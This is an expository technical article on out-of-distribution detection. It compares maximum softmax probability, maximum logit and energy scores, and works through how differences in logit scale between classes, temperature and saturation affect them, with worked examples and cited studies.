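# Softmax confidence and out-of-distribution detection when logit scales differ between classes

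## How a classifier's own scores are used to reject unfamiliar inputs

A classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. The networks that process street scenes for self-driving cars give every pixel a label such as road, building or train. Streets also contain things that are not on the list. *Standardized Max Logits* (Jung, Lee et al., 2021) gives the example of a dog on the road. The network has no class for dogs, so it has to give the dog's pixels another label, in this case "road", and a car that relied on that label would not stop.

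Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is meant to catch such errors. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution that supplied the classifier's training data, and OOD otherwise. Most of the OOD inputs considered here, like the dog, belong to none of the known classes. A detector either accepts the classifier's predicted label or rejects the input and passes it to a person or a cautious fallback. The simplest detectors need no extra training and no examples of OOD inputs. They compare a number the classifier already computes with a cut-off. This assumes that the number means the same thing whichever class the classifier predicts, but Jung and colleagues found that in their network the winning scores ran higher for some classes than for others.

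### Three scores from one set of logits

The last layer of a classifier with $K$ classes produces $K$ real numbers, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. Each is an unnormalised score for one class, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

The constant $T$ is the temperature, which is 1 by default. Raising it makes the probabilities more even. Suppose a network with the classes road, sidewalk and car gives a pixel the logits 6, 3 and 1. The exponentials are 403.4, 20.1 and 2.7, so the probability of road is 403.4 divided by 426.2, or 0.947. At $T = 2$, it falls to 0.766.

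Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the largest of these probabilities as a rejection score in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). It now goes by the name maximum softmax probability (MSP). The maximum logit skips the softmax and uses the largest $z_k$ as it stands; Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, made the case for it. A year later came the energy score of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, which combines all the logits:

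$$E = -T \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}$$

Familiar inputs should have low energy, so detectors use $-E$ as the score. A high score then suggests a familiar input in all three cases. At $T = 1$, $-E$ is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits, or log-sum-exp.

| Score at $T = 1$ | Formula | Logits 6, 3, 1 | Logits 3, 0, −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | $\max_k p_k$ | 0.947 | 0.947 |
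| Maximum logit | $\max_k z_k$ | 6 | 3 |
| Negative energy | $\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$ | 6.055 | 3.055 |

Negative energy never strays far from the maximum logit. One term in the sum is $e^{z_{\max}}$, and none of the $K$ terms is larger, so the sum lies between $e^{z_{\max}}$ and $K e^{z_{\max}}$. Taking logarithms at $T = 1$ gives

$$z_{\max} \;\le\; -E \;\le\; z_{\max} + \log K$$

The gap between $-E$ and the maximum logit is at most 1.10 with three classes and 6.91 with a thousand. The gap reaches this upper bound only when the logits for all classes are equal. Liu and colleagues derive the identity $\log \text{MSP} = z_{\max} + E$, so the gap is exactly $-\log \text{MSP}$, which is close to zero for a confident prediction.

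MSP differs from the other two scores in a more basic way, because it depends only on differences between logits. Subtracting 3 from every logit, as in the right-hand column of the table, leaves it unchanged. Liu and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One CIFAR-10 image and one image from SVHN, an unrelated dataset, had MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99 but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11. One pair is weak evidence, and the averages in the same paper are less one-sided. With both cut-offs set to accept 95% of ID images, the energy score accepted 33% of OOD images and MSP accepted 51%, averaged across six OOD datasets. But MSP ranked ID images above OOD images more reliably on two of the six, including SVHN.

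The temperature can also change which inputs look most familiar. Kalita and Singh (2026) write in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* that temperature scaling leaves the ranking by MSP unchanged. This is true with two classes but can fail with three. For example, the ranking reverses between an input with logits 10, 9 and 0 and one with logits 10, 8.2 and 8.2. Their MSPs are 0.731 and 0.752 at $T = 1$, but 0.620 and 0.552 at $T = 2$.

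### Choosing the cut-off

For any score $S$, the rule is to accept input $x$ if $S(x) \ge \lambda$ and reject it otherwise. The false rejection rate is the share of ID inputs that the rule rejects, and the missed detection rate is the share of OOD inputs that it accepts. Raising $\lambda$ increases false rejections and reduces missed detections.

Developers usually set $\lambda$ from ID data alone, because they don't know in advance what the OOD inputs will look like. They compute scores for ID inputs held out from training and place $\lambda$ at the 5th percentile, so that 95% of those inputs pass. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) does this with 48,365 validation images from ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. About 2,400 of those images score below $\lambda$, regardless of which OOD images arrive later.

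The 95% figure is a convention that makes results comparable between papers. A hospital or a car maker would have to choose its own figure by weighing the harm of a false alarm against the harm of missing an unfamiliar input. The threshold is also global, with a single $\lambda$ for every predicted class. It holds the false rejection rate at about 5% over all ID inputs, but does not fix the rate within each class.

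### Measuring a detector

The most common summary measure, AUROC, does not require choosing a cut-off $\lambda$. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows how the two error rates trade off as $\lambda$ changes. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen ID input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input. A detector that does no better than chance gets 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%.

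Average precision is a stricter measure than AUROC when OOD inputs are rare. Precision is the share of rejected inputs that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector rejects. Average precision is the mean precision over all levels of recall, in effect the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR). A random detector's average precision roughly equals the share of OOD inputs in the test data. In BDD-Anomaly, a set of real driving images that Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues assembled, unfamiliar objects fill 0.83% of an image on average. The maximum logit reached an AUROC of 92.6% there but an AUPR of 5.4%. The detector ranks most pixels correctly, but ordinary pixels so outnumber unfamiliar ones that even a low false rejection rate produces more false rejections than correct ones.

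FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, needs the most care because researchers disagree on which inputs are the positives. Liu and colleagues treat ID images as positive. They set the cut-off so that 95% of ID images pass and measure the share of OOD images that also pass, so their FPR95 is a missed detection rate. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) uses the measure the same way, as do Rozumnyi and colleagues and most work on image classification. Jung and colleagues, who segment road scenes, treat the unexpected pixels as positive. They set the cut-off to catch 95% of those pixels and measure the share of ordinary pixels that it also rejects, so their FPR95 is a false rejection rate.

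Similar FPR95 values can describe opposite errors. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Liu and colleagues, MSP had an FPR95 of 51%, meaning that it accepted about half of the OOD images. Jung and colleagues report an FPR95 of 45% for MSP on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, a benchmark of real obstacles on roads, but there it means that the detector rejected nearly half of the ordinary pixels to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels. The segmentation version also needs labelled OOD pixels to set its cut-off, which a developer would not have before deployment.

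The split does not exactly follow the type of task. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues count false alarms for whole images as well as for pixels. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes the false positive rate in words as the chance of mistaking an ID sample for OOD, but its formula computes the chance that an OOD sample is accepted as ID. Swapping the two classes and reversing the sign of the score leaves AUROC unchanged but can change average precision.

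### The two baselines, then and now

Hendrycks and Gimpel found MSP useful for ranking inputs, but did not present it as a trustworthy probability. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. Real digits tended to score higher still, and the AUROC for digits against noise was 90%. For CIFAR-10 images against a mixture of unfamiliar scenes and noise, it was 96%. The method did much worse when the unfamiliar material resembled the training data. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, the AUROC was only 61% on weblogs. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and calls MSP a baseline that is not trivial to beat.

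The argument for using the maximum logit is that MSP can be low for ordinary images when a large label set, such as ImageNet's, contains many similar classes. A photograph of one dog breed may get high logits for several breeds. If the top three are 12, 11.8 and 11.7 and the rest are negligible, MSP is only 0.39, while the maximum logit is still 12. A detector using MSP may therefore reject the photograph because its exact breed is hard to determine. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues found almost no difference on CIFAR-10, where average AUROC was 90.08% for MSP and 90.22% for the maximum logit. On ImageNet the maximum logit raised it from 85.2% to 87.2%, and on Places365, a set of scene photographs, from 76.0% to 85.8%.

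Much of that last gain came from artificial images. AUROC rose from 72% to 98% against computer-generated blobs, but only from 61% to 64% against real scenes from classes outside the list. The driving results are more persuasive. In BDD-Anomaly, the unfamiliar objects were motorcycles, bicycles and trains that the researchers had kept out of the training images, and the false rejection rate at 95% detection fell from 24.5% to 14.0%. Both scores produced false alarms along the outlines of objects, but the maximum logit produced fewer. The paper's explanation is that one class's logit can take over from another's at a boundary without the maximum dipping.

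MSP and the maximum logit are still standard points of comparison; *DriveOSS* (2026), a benchmark for driving scenes, includes both. Their performance depends heavily on the test. Rozumnyi and colleagues built a hard one from 655 mislabelled images in ImageNet's validation set that show none of its thousand classes, such as a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled as an electric ray. They ran 21 detectors on eight networks, with the cut-off set to accept 95% of ID images. Depending on the network, MSP missed between 70.5% and 85.8% of the OOD images, and the maximum logit missed between 67.8% and 87.0%. The maximum logit did better on seven of the eight networks by this measure. By AUROC, though, MSP was ahead on four networks, behind on three and tied on one, so the maximum logit's advantage is mainly at that cut-off rather than in the overall ranking.

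The strongest detectors in the comparison mostly came from the Mahalanobis family, which measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the ID classes. Even so, the lowest missed detection rate of any combination was 64.4%. On the most accurate network, the best detector missed 65.0% of the OOD images, only slightly fewer than the 67.8% missed by the maximum logit, but its AUROC was much higher, at 84.2% compared with 72.0%. Both measures are therefore needed to judge how far the old baselines have fallen behind.

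Studies have not found a consistent ranking of MSP, maximum logit and energy. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compared them on three networks, and a different score performed best on each. In *MARVEL* (2026), which trains networks for medical images with uneven class frequencies, MSP had a higher AUROC than the maximum logit and energy on all three datasets, including one where it reached 91.7% against 84.6% for the maximum logit. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, link such changes in ranking to the geometry of a network's learned features and to how far the OOD data lie from the training data. *CORE* (2026) describes a limit shared by all three scores, which is that no score using only the logits can tell an OOD input from a familiar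 one if their logits are equally confident.

MSP has worked best for the other task Hendrycks and Gimpel used it for, flagging ID inputs that the classifier has mislabelled. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that simple probability scores did best at this task for both network types they tested. Kalita and Singh tried checking whether a prediction stays the same after small changes to the image. On clean images, this method did worse than MSP in every model family, and for one group of networks its AUROC was 0.057 lower while it used 8 to 15 times the computation.

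## What it means for logit scales to differ between classes

Whether a maximum logit of 9 suggests a familiar input depends on the scores that familiar inputs usually get, and these can vary with the predicted class. To compare classes, take all the ID inputs that a network assigns to class $c$ and compute the mean and standard deviation of their maximum logits:

$$\mu_c = \mathbb{E}\left[z_{\max}(x) \mid \hat{y}(x) = c\right], \qquad \sigma_c = \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}\left[z_{\max}(x) \mid \hat{y}(x) = c\right]}$$

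Here $\hat{y}(x)$ is the class the network predicts for input $x$. The two numbers together make up the class logit scale. The grouping uses the predicted class rather than the true one because a detector in use has only the prediction. The statistics therefore include some of the network's mistakes. For example, a truck misclassified as a car counts towards the scale for cars.

In a hypothetical example used from here on, the maximum logit has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2 for class A, and a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1 for class B. A maximum logit of 9 is therefore 1.5 standard deviations below average for A but 2 above average for B. Pooling the classes hides this difference. If equally many inputs fall in each class, the pooled mean is 9.5 and the pooled standard deviation is 3.0, which describes neither class.

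Logit scales differ between classes in real networks, even when every class has the same number of training images. Ravikumar and Roy (2022), in *Norm-Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 and plotted the winning logits for three of its ten predicted classes. The distributions had different centres and shapes. At a logit of 20, the density was about 0.038 for one class and 0.018 for another. By their reading of the plot, a cut-off of 20 could separate the first of these classes from random noise, but not the other two. They also treat the density as a measure of how certain the prediction is, but it only measures how common a score is among familiar inputs assigned to the class. Certainty also depends on how often unfamiliar inputs assigned to that class get the same score.

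The gap of 5 between A and B is deliberately large. In a CIFAR-10 network that Liang and colleagues measured, the maximum logit averaged 9.02 on CIFAR-10 images and 5.51 on the unrelated SVHN images, a gap of about 3.5. Absolute levels also vary between networks (20 was an ordinary score in Ravikumar and Roy's experiment), so class logit scales are comparable only within a single trained network.

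### Three quantities that resemble the class logit scale

Each class has its own output unit, which produces a logit for every input, including those that the network assigns elsewhere. Statistics for that unit over all inputs mix a few winning logits with many losing ones. Suppose A and B belong to a ten-class problem in which each class receives a tenth of the inputs. Suppose also that on inputs assigned to other classes, both units have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The results then look quite different:

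| Quantity | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Winning logits, inputs assigned to the class: mean (standard deviation) | 12 (2) | 7 (1) |
| The class's output unit, all inputs: mean (standard deviation) | 1.2 (3.8) | 0.7 (2.3) |
| Share of the training data | 10% | 10% |

The difference between the means shrinks from 5 to 0.5, and most of each unit's spread now comes from the difference between its winning and losing logits. Liang and colleagues measured an average of −0.12 for losing logits in the same CIFAR-10 network, so an average of 0 is realistic. The distinction matters for Ravikumar and Roy because their plot groups inputs by predicted class, while their correction formula averages each output unit over the whole training set.

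The length of the logit vector, $\|z\| = \sqrt{\sum_k z_k^2}$, is computed for each input from all its logits. The vectors (6, 3, 1) and (6, −5, −5) have the same maximum, but their lengths are 6.8 and 9.3. Giving every input a logit vector of the same length would therefore not give every class the same mean and standard deviation.

Class frequency is a property of the training data that can affect the scores, but the CIFAR-10 result shows that logit scales can differ between classes even when the classes are equally frequent.

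### The parts of a logit

The last layer of a network receives a list of numbers, the feature vector $h$, that summarises the input. It holds a weight vector $w_k$ and a constant, the bias $b_k$, for each class. The logit is

$$z_k = w_k^\top h + b_k = \|w_k\|\,\|h\|\cos\theta_k + b_k$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the two vectors. A logit can thus be large because the weight vector is long, because the feature vector is long, because the two point in similar directions, or because the bias is high. Kim and Kim (2019), in *Adjusting Decision Boundary for Class Imbalanced Learning*, use this form without the bias to show what a longer weight vector does. When an input's features make the same acute angle with two weight vectors, the class with the longer one wins.

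The same formula gives the class logit scale. Let $m_c$ be the mean feature vector of the ID inputs assigned to class $c$, and $\Sigma_c$ their covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. Then

$$\mu_c = w_c^\top m_c + b_c, \qquad \sigma_c^2 = w_c^\top \Sigma_c\, w_c$$

The bias shifts the mean logit but has no direct effect on the standard deviation. Doubling the length of the weight vector doubles the standard deviation and the part of the mean that comes from the features, if the same inputs still fall in the class.

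Two quite different networks could give class A a typical winning logit of 12 and class B one of 7. In the first, the projection of a feature vector onto the direction of its class's weight vector has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 for both classes. Class A has a weight vector of length 2 and no bias, while class B has a weight vector of length 1 and a bias of 1, so their mean logits are 12 and 7. In the second network, all weight vectors have length 1 and all biases are zero. Typical features in class A have length 15 and a cosine of 0.8 with their weight vector, giving a logit of 12, and those in class B have length 10 and a cosine of 0.7, giving 7. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases from the winning logits alone, so they have to measure the weight lengths, biases, feature lengths and cosines separately.

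### Weights and biases in balanced data

When classes have equal numbers of training examples, their weight vectors tend to end up with similar lengths. The broadest evidence comes from *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020). They trained three types of network on seven balanced image datasets, including ImageNet, and continued long after the networks had almost stopped making errors on the training images. The standard deviation of the weight vectors' lengths across classes, divided by their average length, fell as training progressed. The lengths of the class means, measured from the average of all features, also became more equal.

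These changes are part of what the paper calls neural collapse. In its ideal form, all training images of a class have the same feature vector, the class means are equally long and equally far apart, and each weight vector points in the direction of its class mean. The network then assigns each image to the class whose mean is nearest to the image's feature vector. Complete collapse would remove differences in class logit scale on the training data, because the winning logit would be the same for every training image.

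Later measurements of the weights are consistent with this. Kim and Kim found "relatively uniform" weight lengths in a balanced dataset. When class frequencies were uneven, the most common class had the longest weight vector and the rarest had the shortest. *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2019) also reports that weight length rises with the number of training examples. In *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found balanced weight lengths in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, so the pattern also holds with a thousand classes.

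The best figures for biases come from Begon and Geurts, in *Sample-free white-box out-of-distribution detection for deep learning*. They trained three types of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. The standard deviation of the biases was around 0.1 or 0.01, while the average winning logit was between 10.2 and 13.5. Biases this similar could hardly account for a gap of 5, or even 1. The paper also describes weight lengths as relatively constant across classes, but its table gives the spread of individual weights, not of the lengths.

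Comparing weight lengths is complicated because the classification loss does not determine them by itself. Adding the same vector to every $w_k$ adds the same amount to all of an input's logits, which changes the weight lengths and the maximum logit but not the softmax probabilities. In practice, training also includes a small penalty on large weights, which pushes the average weight vector towards zero. Begon and Geurts found that this average vector had a length of at most a few millionths, so an arbitrary shared vector did not distort the lengths in their networks.

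Small differences in weight length remain, but their effect is modest. With no bias, a weight vector 5% longer raises a winning logit of 12 by 0.6. Weight length alone would explain the difference between the means of A and B only if A's vector were 71% longer than B's. Even that would not explain the standard deviations, because lengthening B's vector by 71% would raise its standard deviation to only 1.7, below A's 2. In balanced data, then, large differences in scale are more likely to come from the features. For unbalanced data, *Long-Tailed Recognition via Weight Balancing* (2022) reports that making the weight lengths exactly equal did not balance the network's outputs across classes.

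### Difficulty, variety and similarity

Features differ between classes partly because some classes are harder to recognise. Zhu and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified every test image correctly in its best class but only 16% in its worst. They cite Cui and colleagues, who earlier attributed such differences to the features rather than the weights. The same work found that the weight vectors of easy classes were at wider angles to the others.

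Zhu and colleagues found that features vary more within harder ImageNet classes. They measured how far feature vectors typically lie from their class mean, relative to the length of that mean. This ratio averaged 0.33 on ImageNet but only 0.00075 on MNIST, a much easier dataset of handwritten digits, so neural collapse was almost complete on MNIST but far from complete on ImageNet. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of the task is one reason. Another is that modern training often stops early and uses randomly altered copies of the images, whereas Papyan and colleagues trained for hundreds of passes on unaltered images. When Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in the standard way, the difference in spread between easy and hard classes grew throughout training.

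Only feature variation along $w_c$ affects $\sigma_c$, so a more varied class does not necessarily have a more variable winning logit. A ResNet-50, for example, has 2,048 features. Suppose that a class's mean feature vector points along its weight vector, that the bias is zero and that the spread ratio is 0.33. Then $\sigma_c$ is 33% of $\mu_c$ if the features vary only along the weight vector, but less than 1% if they vary equally in all 2,048 directions. For A and B, $\sigma_c$ is 17% and 14% of $\mu_c$, well within this range. Measuring total feature spread therefore gives only an upper limit on the logit's spread.

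The mean logit $\mu_c$ depends on the features only through their mean $m_c$, so more variety within a class doesn't lower $\mu_c$ if $m_c$ stays the same. Variety does have an effect when all feature vectors have the same length, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, giving a more varied class a shorter mean vector.

Similarity between classes can raise or lower winning logits. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, depends only on the differences between logits. Its gradient for each logit is $p_k - y_k$, where $p_k$ is the softmax probability of class $k$ and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so training does little more to change the logits once the correct class has a probability close to 1. Suppose an image's features point exactly along the weight vector of its class, all weight vectors have length 1, and there are no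 biases. If the nearest rival class's weight vector is at 90°, features of length 8 produce a winning logit of 8 and a margin of 8 over that rival. At 60°, the rival's logit is 4, so the margin is only 4. The network could restore the margin by doubling the length of the features, which would raise the winning logit to 16. If many images of the class instead had features between the two weight vectors, their cosines with the correct weight vector would fall, and so would their winning logits.

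The direction of the effect therefore has to be measured, and much of the available evidence concerns probabilities instead of logits. In a network with standard training, Zhu and colleagues found that the correct class's probability exceeded the highest probability among the other classes by an average of 0.236 in the easiest third of classes and 0.093 in the hardest third. This confirms that hard classes have smaller probability margins, but it does not establish that their maximum logits are lower.

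The measured scale also depends on which ID inputs are used to measure it. Kim and Kim compared the directions of training and test features in a version of CIFAR-10 with uneven class frequencies. For the rarest class, the centres of the training and test features were nearly 40° apart. If the class's weight vector pointed at the training centre, test features of the same length at the test centre would have a logit about 23% lower, because the cosine of 40° is 0.77. Logit statistics from training images can therefore be too high for new images of the same class.

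### Image-text models

CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and their captions, removes several of these factors. To classify an image, it computes one vector for the image and one for a short text describing each class. It scales all these vectors to length 1 and compares them by cosine, with no bias term. The released models multiply the cosine by a constant of about 100. Neither weight length nor feature length can differ between classes, so any difference in logit scale must come from the angles between the image and text vectors.

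Fixing the lengths does not make the classes equally easy. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model on ImageNet, it was 91.4% accurate on the easiest third of classes and 57.0% on the hardest third. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch scored 88.5% and 52.6%, a gap of almost the same size. Accuracies are only indirect evidence about logits. Liang and colleagues come closer to a direct measurement. They plot the mean and range of several detection scores for each predicted class, using a CLIP model and twenty ImageNet classes, but they don't give the numbers for each class.

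Maximum logits averaged over all classes indicate how much a difference between classes would matter. On one CLIP model, the average was 30.82 for ImageNet images, 28.72 for pictures of textures and 26.48 for iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs used as OOD data. The gaps of 2.1 and 4.3 between ImageNet and the other two correspond to only 0.02 and 0.04 in cosine similarity. If the average cosines of two familiar classes differed by 0.03, that difference would be larger than the average gap between ImageNet and the texture pictures.

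## How softmax confidence, the maximum logit and energy respond to class scales

When two classes differ in logit scale, the maximum logit differs by the full amount and energy by nearly as much, but the maximum softmax probability (MSP) differs only if the distances between logits also differ.

### MSP in terms of margins

Let $c$ be the predicted class and $m_k = z_c - z_k$ its margin over another class $k$. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{z_c/T}$ gives

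$$\text{MSP} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \ne c} e^{-m_k/T}}$$

No margin is negative, so each rival class adds between 0 and 1 to the sum. At $T = 1$, a rival whose logit is 1 below the top logit adds 0.37, and one 5 below adds only 0.007. MSP therefore depends mostly on the nearest rivals. Kalita and Singh tested several scores for detecting misclassified images, with four networks on four datasets. The average AUROC was 0.876 for MSP and 0.874 for the margin over the runner-up alone.

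Rearranging the formula at $T = 1$ gives

$$\log \frac{\text{MSP}}{1 - \text{MSP}} = -\log \sum_{k \ne c} e^{-m_k}$$

The right-hand side is a soft minimum of the margins. It equals the margin when there is one competing class and falls below the smallest margin when there are several. A threshold of 0.9 on MSP is equivalent to a threshold of 2.2 on this soft minimum, so a global MSP threshold is easier to pass for classes whose margins are usually large.

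Suppose a network has three classes, A, B and C, and that A and B have the logit scales used before: a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2 for A, and 7 and 1 for B. It assigns an ID input to B and an OOD input to A:

| Input | Logits (A, B, C) | Margins | MSP | Maximum logit | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 3, 6, 2 | 3, 4 | 0.936 | 6 | 6.07 |
| OOD | 9, 4, 3 | 5, 6 | 0.991 | 9 | 9.01 |
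| ID, with 5 added to every logit | 8, 11, 7 | 3, 4 | 0.936 | 11 | 11.07 |

All three scores rank the OOD input above the original ID input. Comparing each maximum logit with the typical value for its predicted class reverses the order, because the ID input's 6 is one standard deviation below the mean for B and the OOD input's 9 is 1.5 standard deviations below the mean for A.

The last row has the same margins and therefore the same MSP as the first, but its maximum logit and negative energy are now above those of the OOD input. Cross-entropy training does not determine which of the two rows the network produces, because the loss for a correctly classified input is $-\log \text{MSP}$, which is 0.066 in both. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) likewise notes that the softmax probabilities determine the logits only up to an added constant.

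Other parts of training usually restrict this constant. The loss gradients for an input's logits, $p_k - y_k$, sum to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent on the loss leaves the average weight vector unchanged. The penalty on large weights then shrinks it, which is consistent with the almost zero average that Begon and Geurts found. If the biases also average zero, so do the logits of every input, and an offset of 5 is impossible. CLIP's class vectors need not average zero, because they come from text descriptions.

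### What energy inherits

Since $z_{\max} = \log \text{MSP} + (-E)$ at $T = 1$, any change in the maximum logit must change $\log \text{MSP}$, $-E$ or both. Adding a constant to all the logits changes only $-E$. Raising only the winning logit by a small amount $\delta$ raises $-E$ by about $\text{MSP} \times \delta$ and $\log \text{MSP}$ by about $(1 - \text{MSP}) \times \delta$. For the ID input in the table, 94% of the increase goes to $-E$ and 6% to $\log \text{MSP}$. Using energy instead of the maximum logit therefore does little to reduce the effect of differences in class scale, especially for confident predictions. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) accordingly describes negative energy as a smooth approximation of the maximum logit.

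Liu and colleagues consider the information that MSP discards useful. Familiar inputs tend to have higher maximum logits and lower energy, and these differences partly cancel in $\log \text{MSP}$. This cancellation helps when the level of the logits reflects the predicted class instead of the input's familiarity. Whether it helps or hurts overall depends on the network and the task. For finding misclassified images, the maximum logit averaged 0.804 and energy averaged 0.784 in Kalita and Singh's results, both well below MSP.

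The results for OOD detection are mixed. Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, tested the scores on four ImageNet networks, two of them convolutional (ResNet-50 and RegNet) and two of them transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-T). These are the AUROCs, averaged over easier and harder groups of OOD datasets:

| Score | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.6% | 87.1% | 79.8% | 81.5% |
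| Maximum logit | 83.0% | 91.9% | 75.9% | 80.2% |
| Energy | 82.7% | 92.1% | 70.7% | 77.3% |

MSP was the worst of the three scores on the convolutional networks and the best on the transformers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* found the maximum logit best on a Swin Transformer and MSP best on ResNet-50d, a convolutional network, so the pattern does not hold for all networks of the two designs. Neither comparison separates the effect of class scales from the effects of other differences between the networks.

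Gursoy and Mansard identify class offsets as a weakness of energy, arguing that some classes receive larger logits even when the evidence for a particular input is no stronger. They compute each output unit's mean logit over up to 5,000 ID images and subtract it before calculating energy. Each mean includes images where other classes win, so subtracting it can leave most of a difference in winning logits. In the ten-class example, the means for A and B would be 1.2 and 0.7, and subtracting them would reduce the gap between the typical winning logits only from 5 to 4.5. The paper recommends the centred energy as one part of a combined detector, not as a replacement for ordinary energy.

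### What a shared temperature can change

Temperature scaling divides every margin by the same number. No temperature can give the original ID input in the example a higher MSP than the OOD input. The ID input's margins are 3 and 4, compared with 5 and 6 for the OOD input, so both terms in the ID input's sum are larger at every $T$. At $T = 10$, for example, the MSPs are 0.415 for the ID input and 0.464 for the OOD input. More generally, no temperature can reverse the order of two inputs if, after sorting, each margin of one is larger than the corresponding margin of the other. A temperature that depended on the predicted class could correct the order. With $T = 2$ for inputs assigned to A and $T = 1$ for those assigned to B, the OOD input's MSP falls to 0.883 while the ID input's stays at 0.936.

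With two classes there is only one margin, so a shared temperature never changes the ranking. With three or more, the ranking can change because one input may have a larger margin than another over its nearest rival but smaller margins over the other classes. At low temperatures, the smallest margin contributes most to the sum of $e^{-m_k/T}$, so MSP ranks inputs mainly by that margin. At high temperatures, $e^{-m_k/T}$ is close to $1 - m_k/T$, so MSP ranks inputs by their average margin. This explains the earlier reversal between the logits (10, 9, 0), with margins of 1 and 10, and (10, 8.2, 8.2), with two margins of 1.8. The second input scores higher below about $T = 1.15$, and the first scores higher above it.

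*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a four-class example in which three images rank differently by softmax confidence at each of the temperatures 0.3, 1 and 3. One image, whose top logit is equally far above the other three, drops from first to last as the temperature rises.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) shows that such a swap requires the two sums of exponentials to be equal at some temperature. The order changes at that temperature and can stay changed beyond it, so the chosen temperature only has to lie on the other side. The paper therefore underestimates how easily swaps occur when it argues that they affect a vanishingly small share of inputs because the sums are equal only at isolated temperatures. In the paper's example, the logits (−2, −3, −3) and (0, −0.1, −3) swap places at about $T = 1.72$ and stay swapped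 at every higher temperature.

How often this matters is an empirical question. In Kalita and Singh's test on misclassified images, the average AUROC of MSP stayed at 0.876 after temperature scaling.

Much higher temperatures can help detect OOD inputs. *The Open-World Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for OOD Intent Classification* (2022) gives a theorem that if two inputs have the same MSP at $T = 1$, the one with more uneven losing logits scores at least as high as the other at any higher temperature. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* reports that ID images had more uneven losing logits and larger average margins than OOD images. Raising the temperature therefore favoured the ID images, until $T$ was so high that only the average margin mattered.

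Liang and colleagues use the average margin itself as a score, which they call LogitGap. They argue that its advantage over MSP increases with temperature. As temperature approaches infinity, however, the two scores rank inputs in the same order, so the advantage must disappear.

### Saturation near 1

MSP changes very little once margins are large. With one competing class, it is 0.9991 at a margin of 7 and 0.999994 at a margin of 12. This compression does not change the order of the scores, which is all that AUROC and decisions based on a percentile cut-off depend on. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) notes that large logits push MSP towards 1 for both correct and incorrect predictions. In its experiments, however, the networks with larger logits separated the two slightly better, with an AUROC of about 0.84 compared with 0.82 to 0.83.

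Rounding can give different inputs the same MSP, which destroys their order. Half precision, a common 16-bit format, rounds values within about 0.00024 of 1 to 1, and with a single rival MSP gets that close at a margin of 8.3. In bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format, the distance is about 0.002 and the margin is 6.2. In 32-bit arithmetic the margin is about 17. Classes with large margins therefore produce ties first. Storing the logarithm of $\sum_{k \ne c} e^{-m_k}$ instead of MSP avoids most of these ties and keeps the same ranking. Normalising the length of each input's logit vector during training can also limit extreme confidence.

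### When a scale difference reaches the margins

The average margin over class $k$, among inputs assigned to class $c$, is $\mu_c$ minus the average of $z_k$ for those same inputs. A high $\mu_c$ therefore raises MSP only if the other logits do not rise with it. Suppose that A and B belong to a ten-class problem, that their typical winning logits are 12 and 7, and that the nine losing logits of each input are equal:

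| Losing logits for A | Losing logits for B | MSP for A | MSP for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.9999 | 0.992 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.858 | 0.992 |

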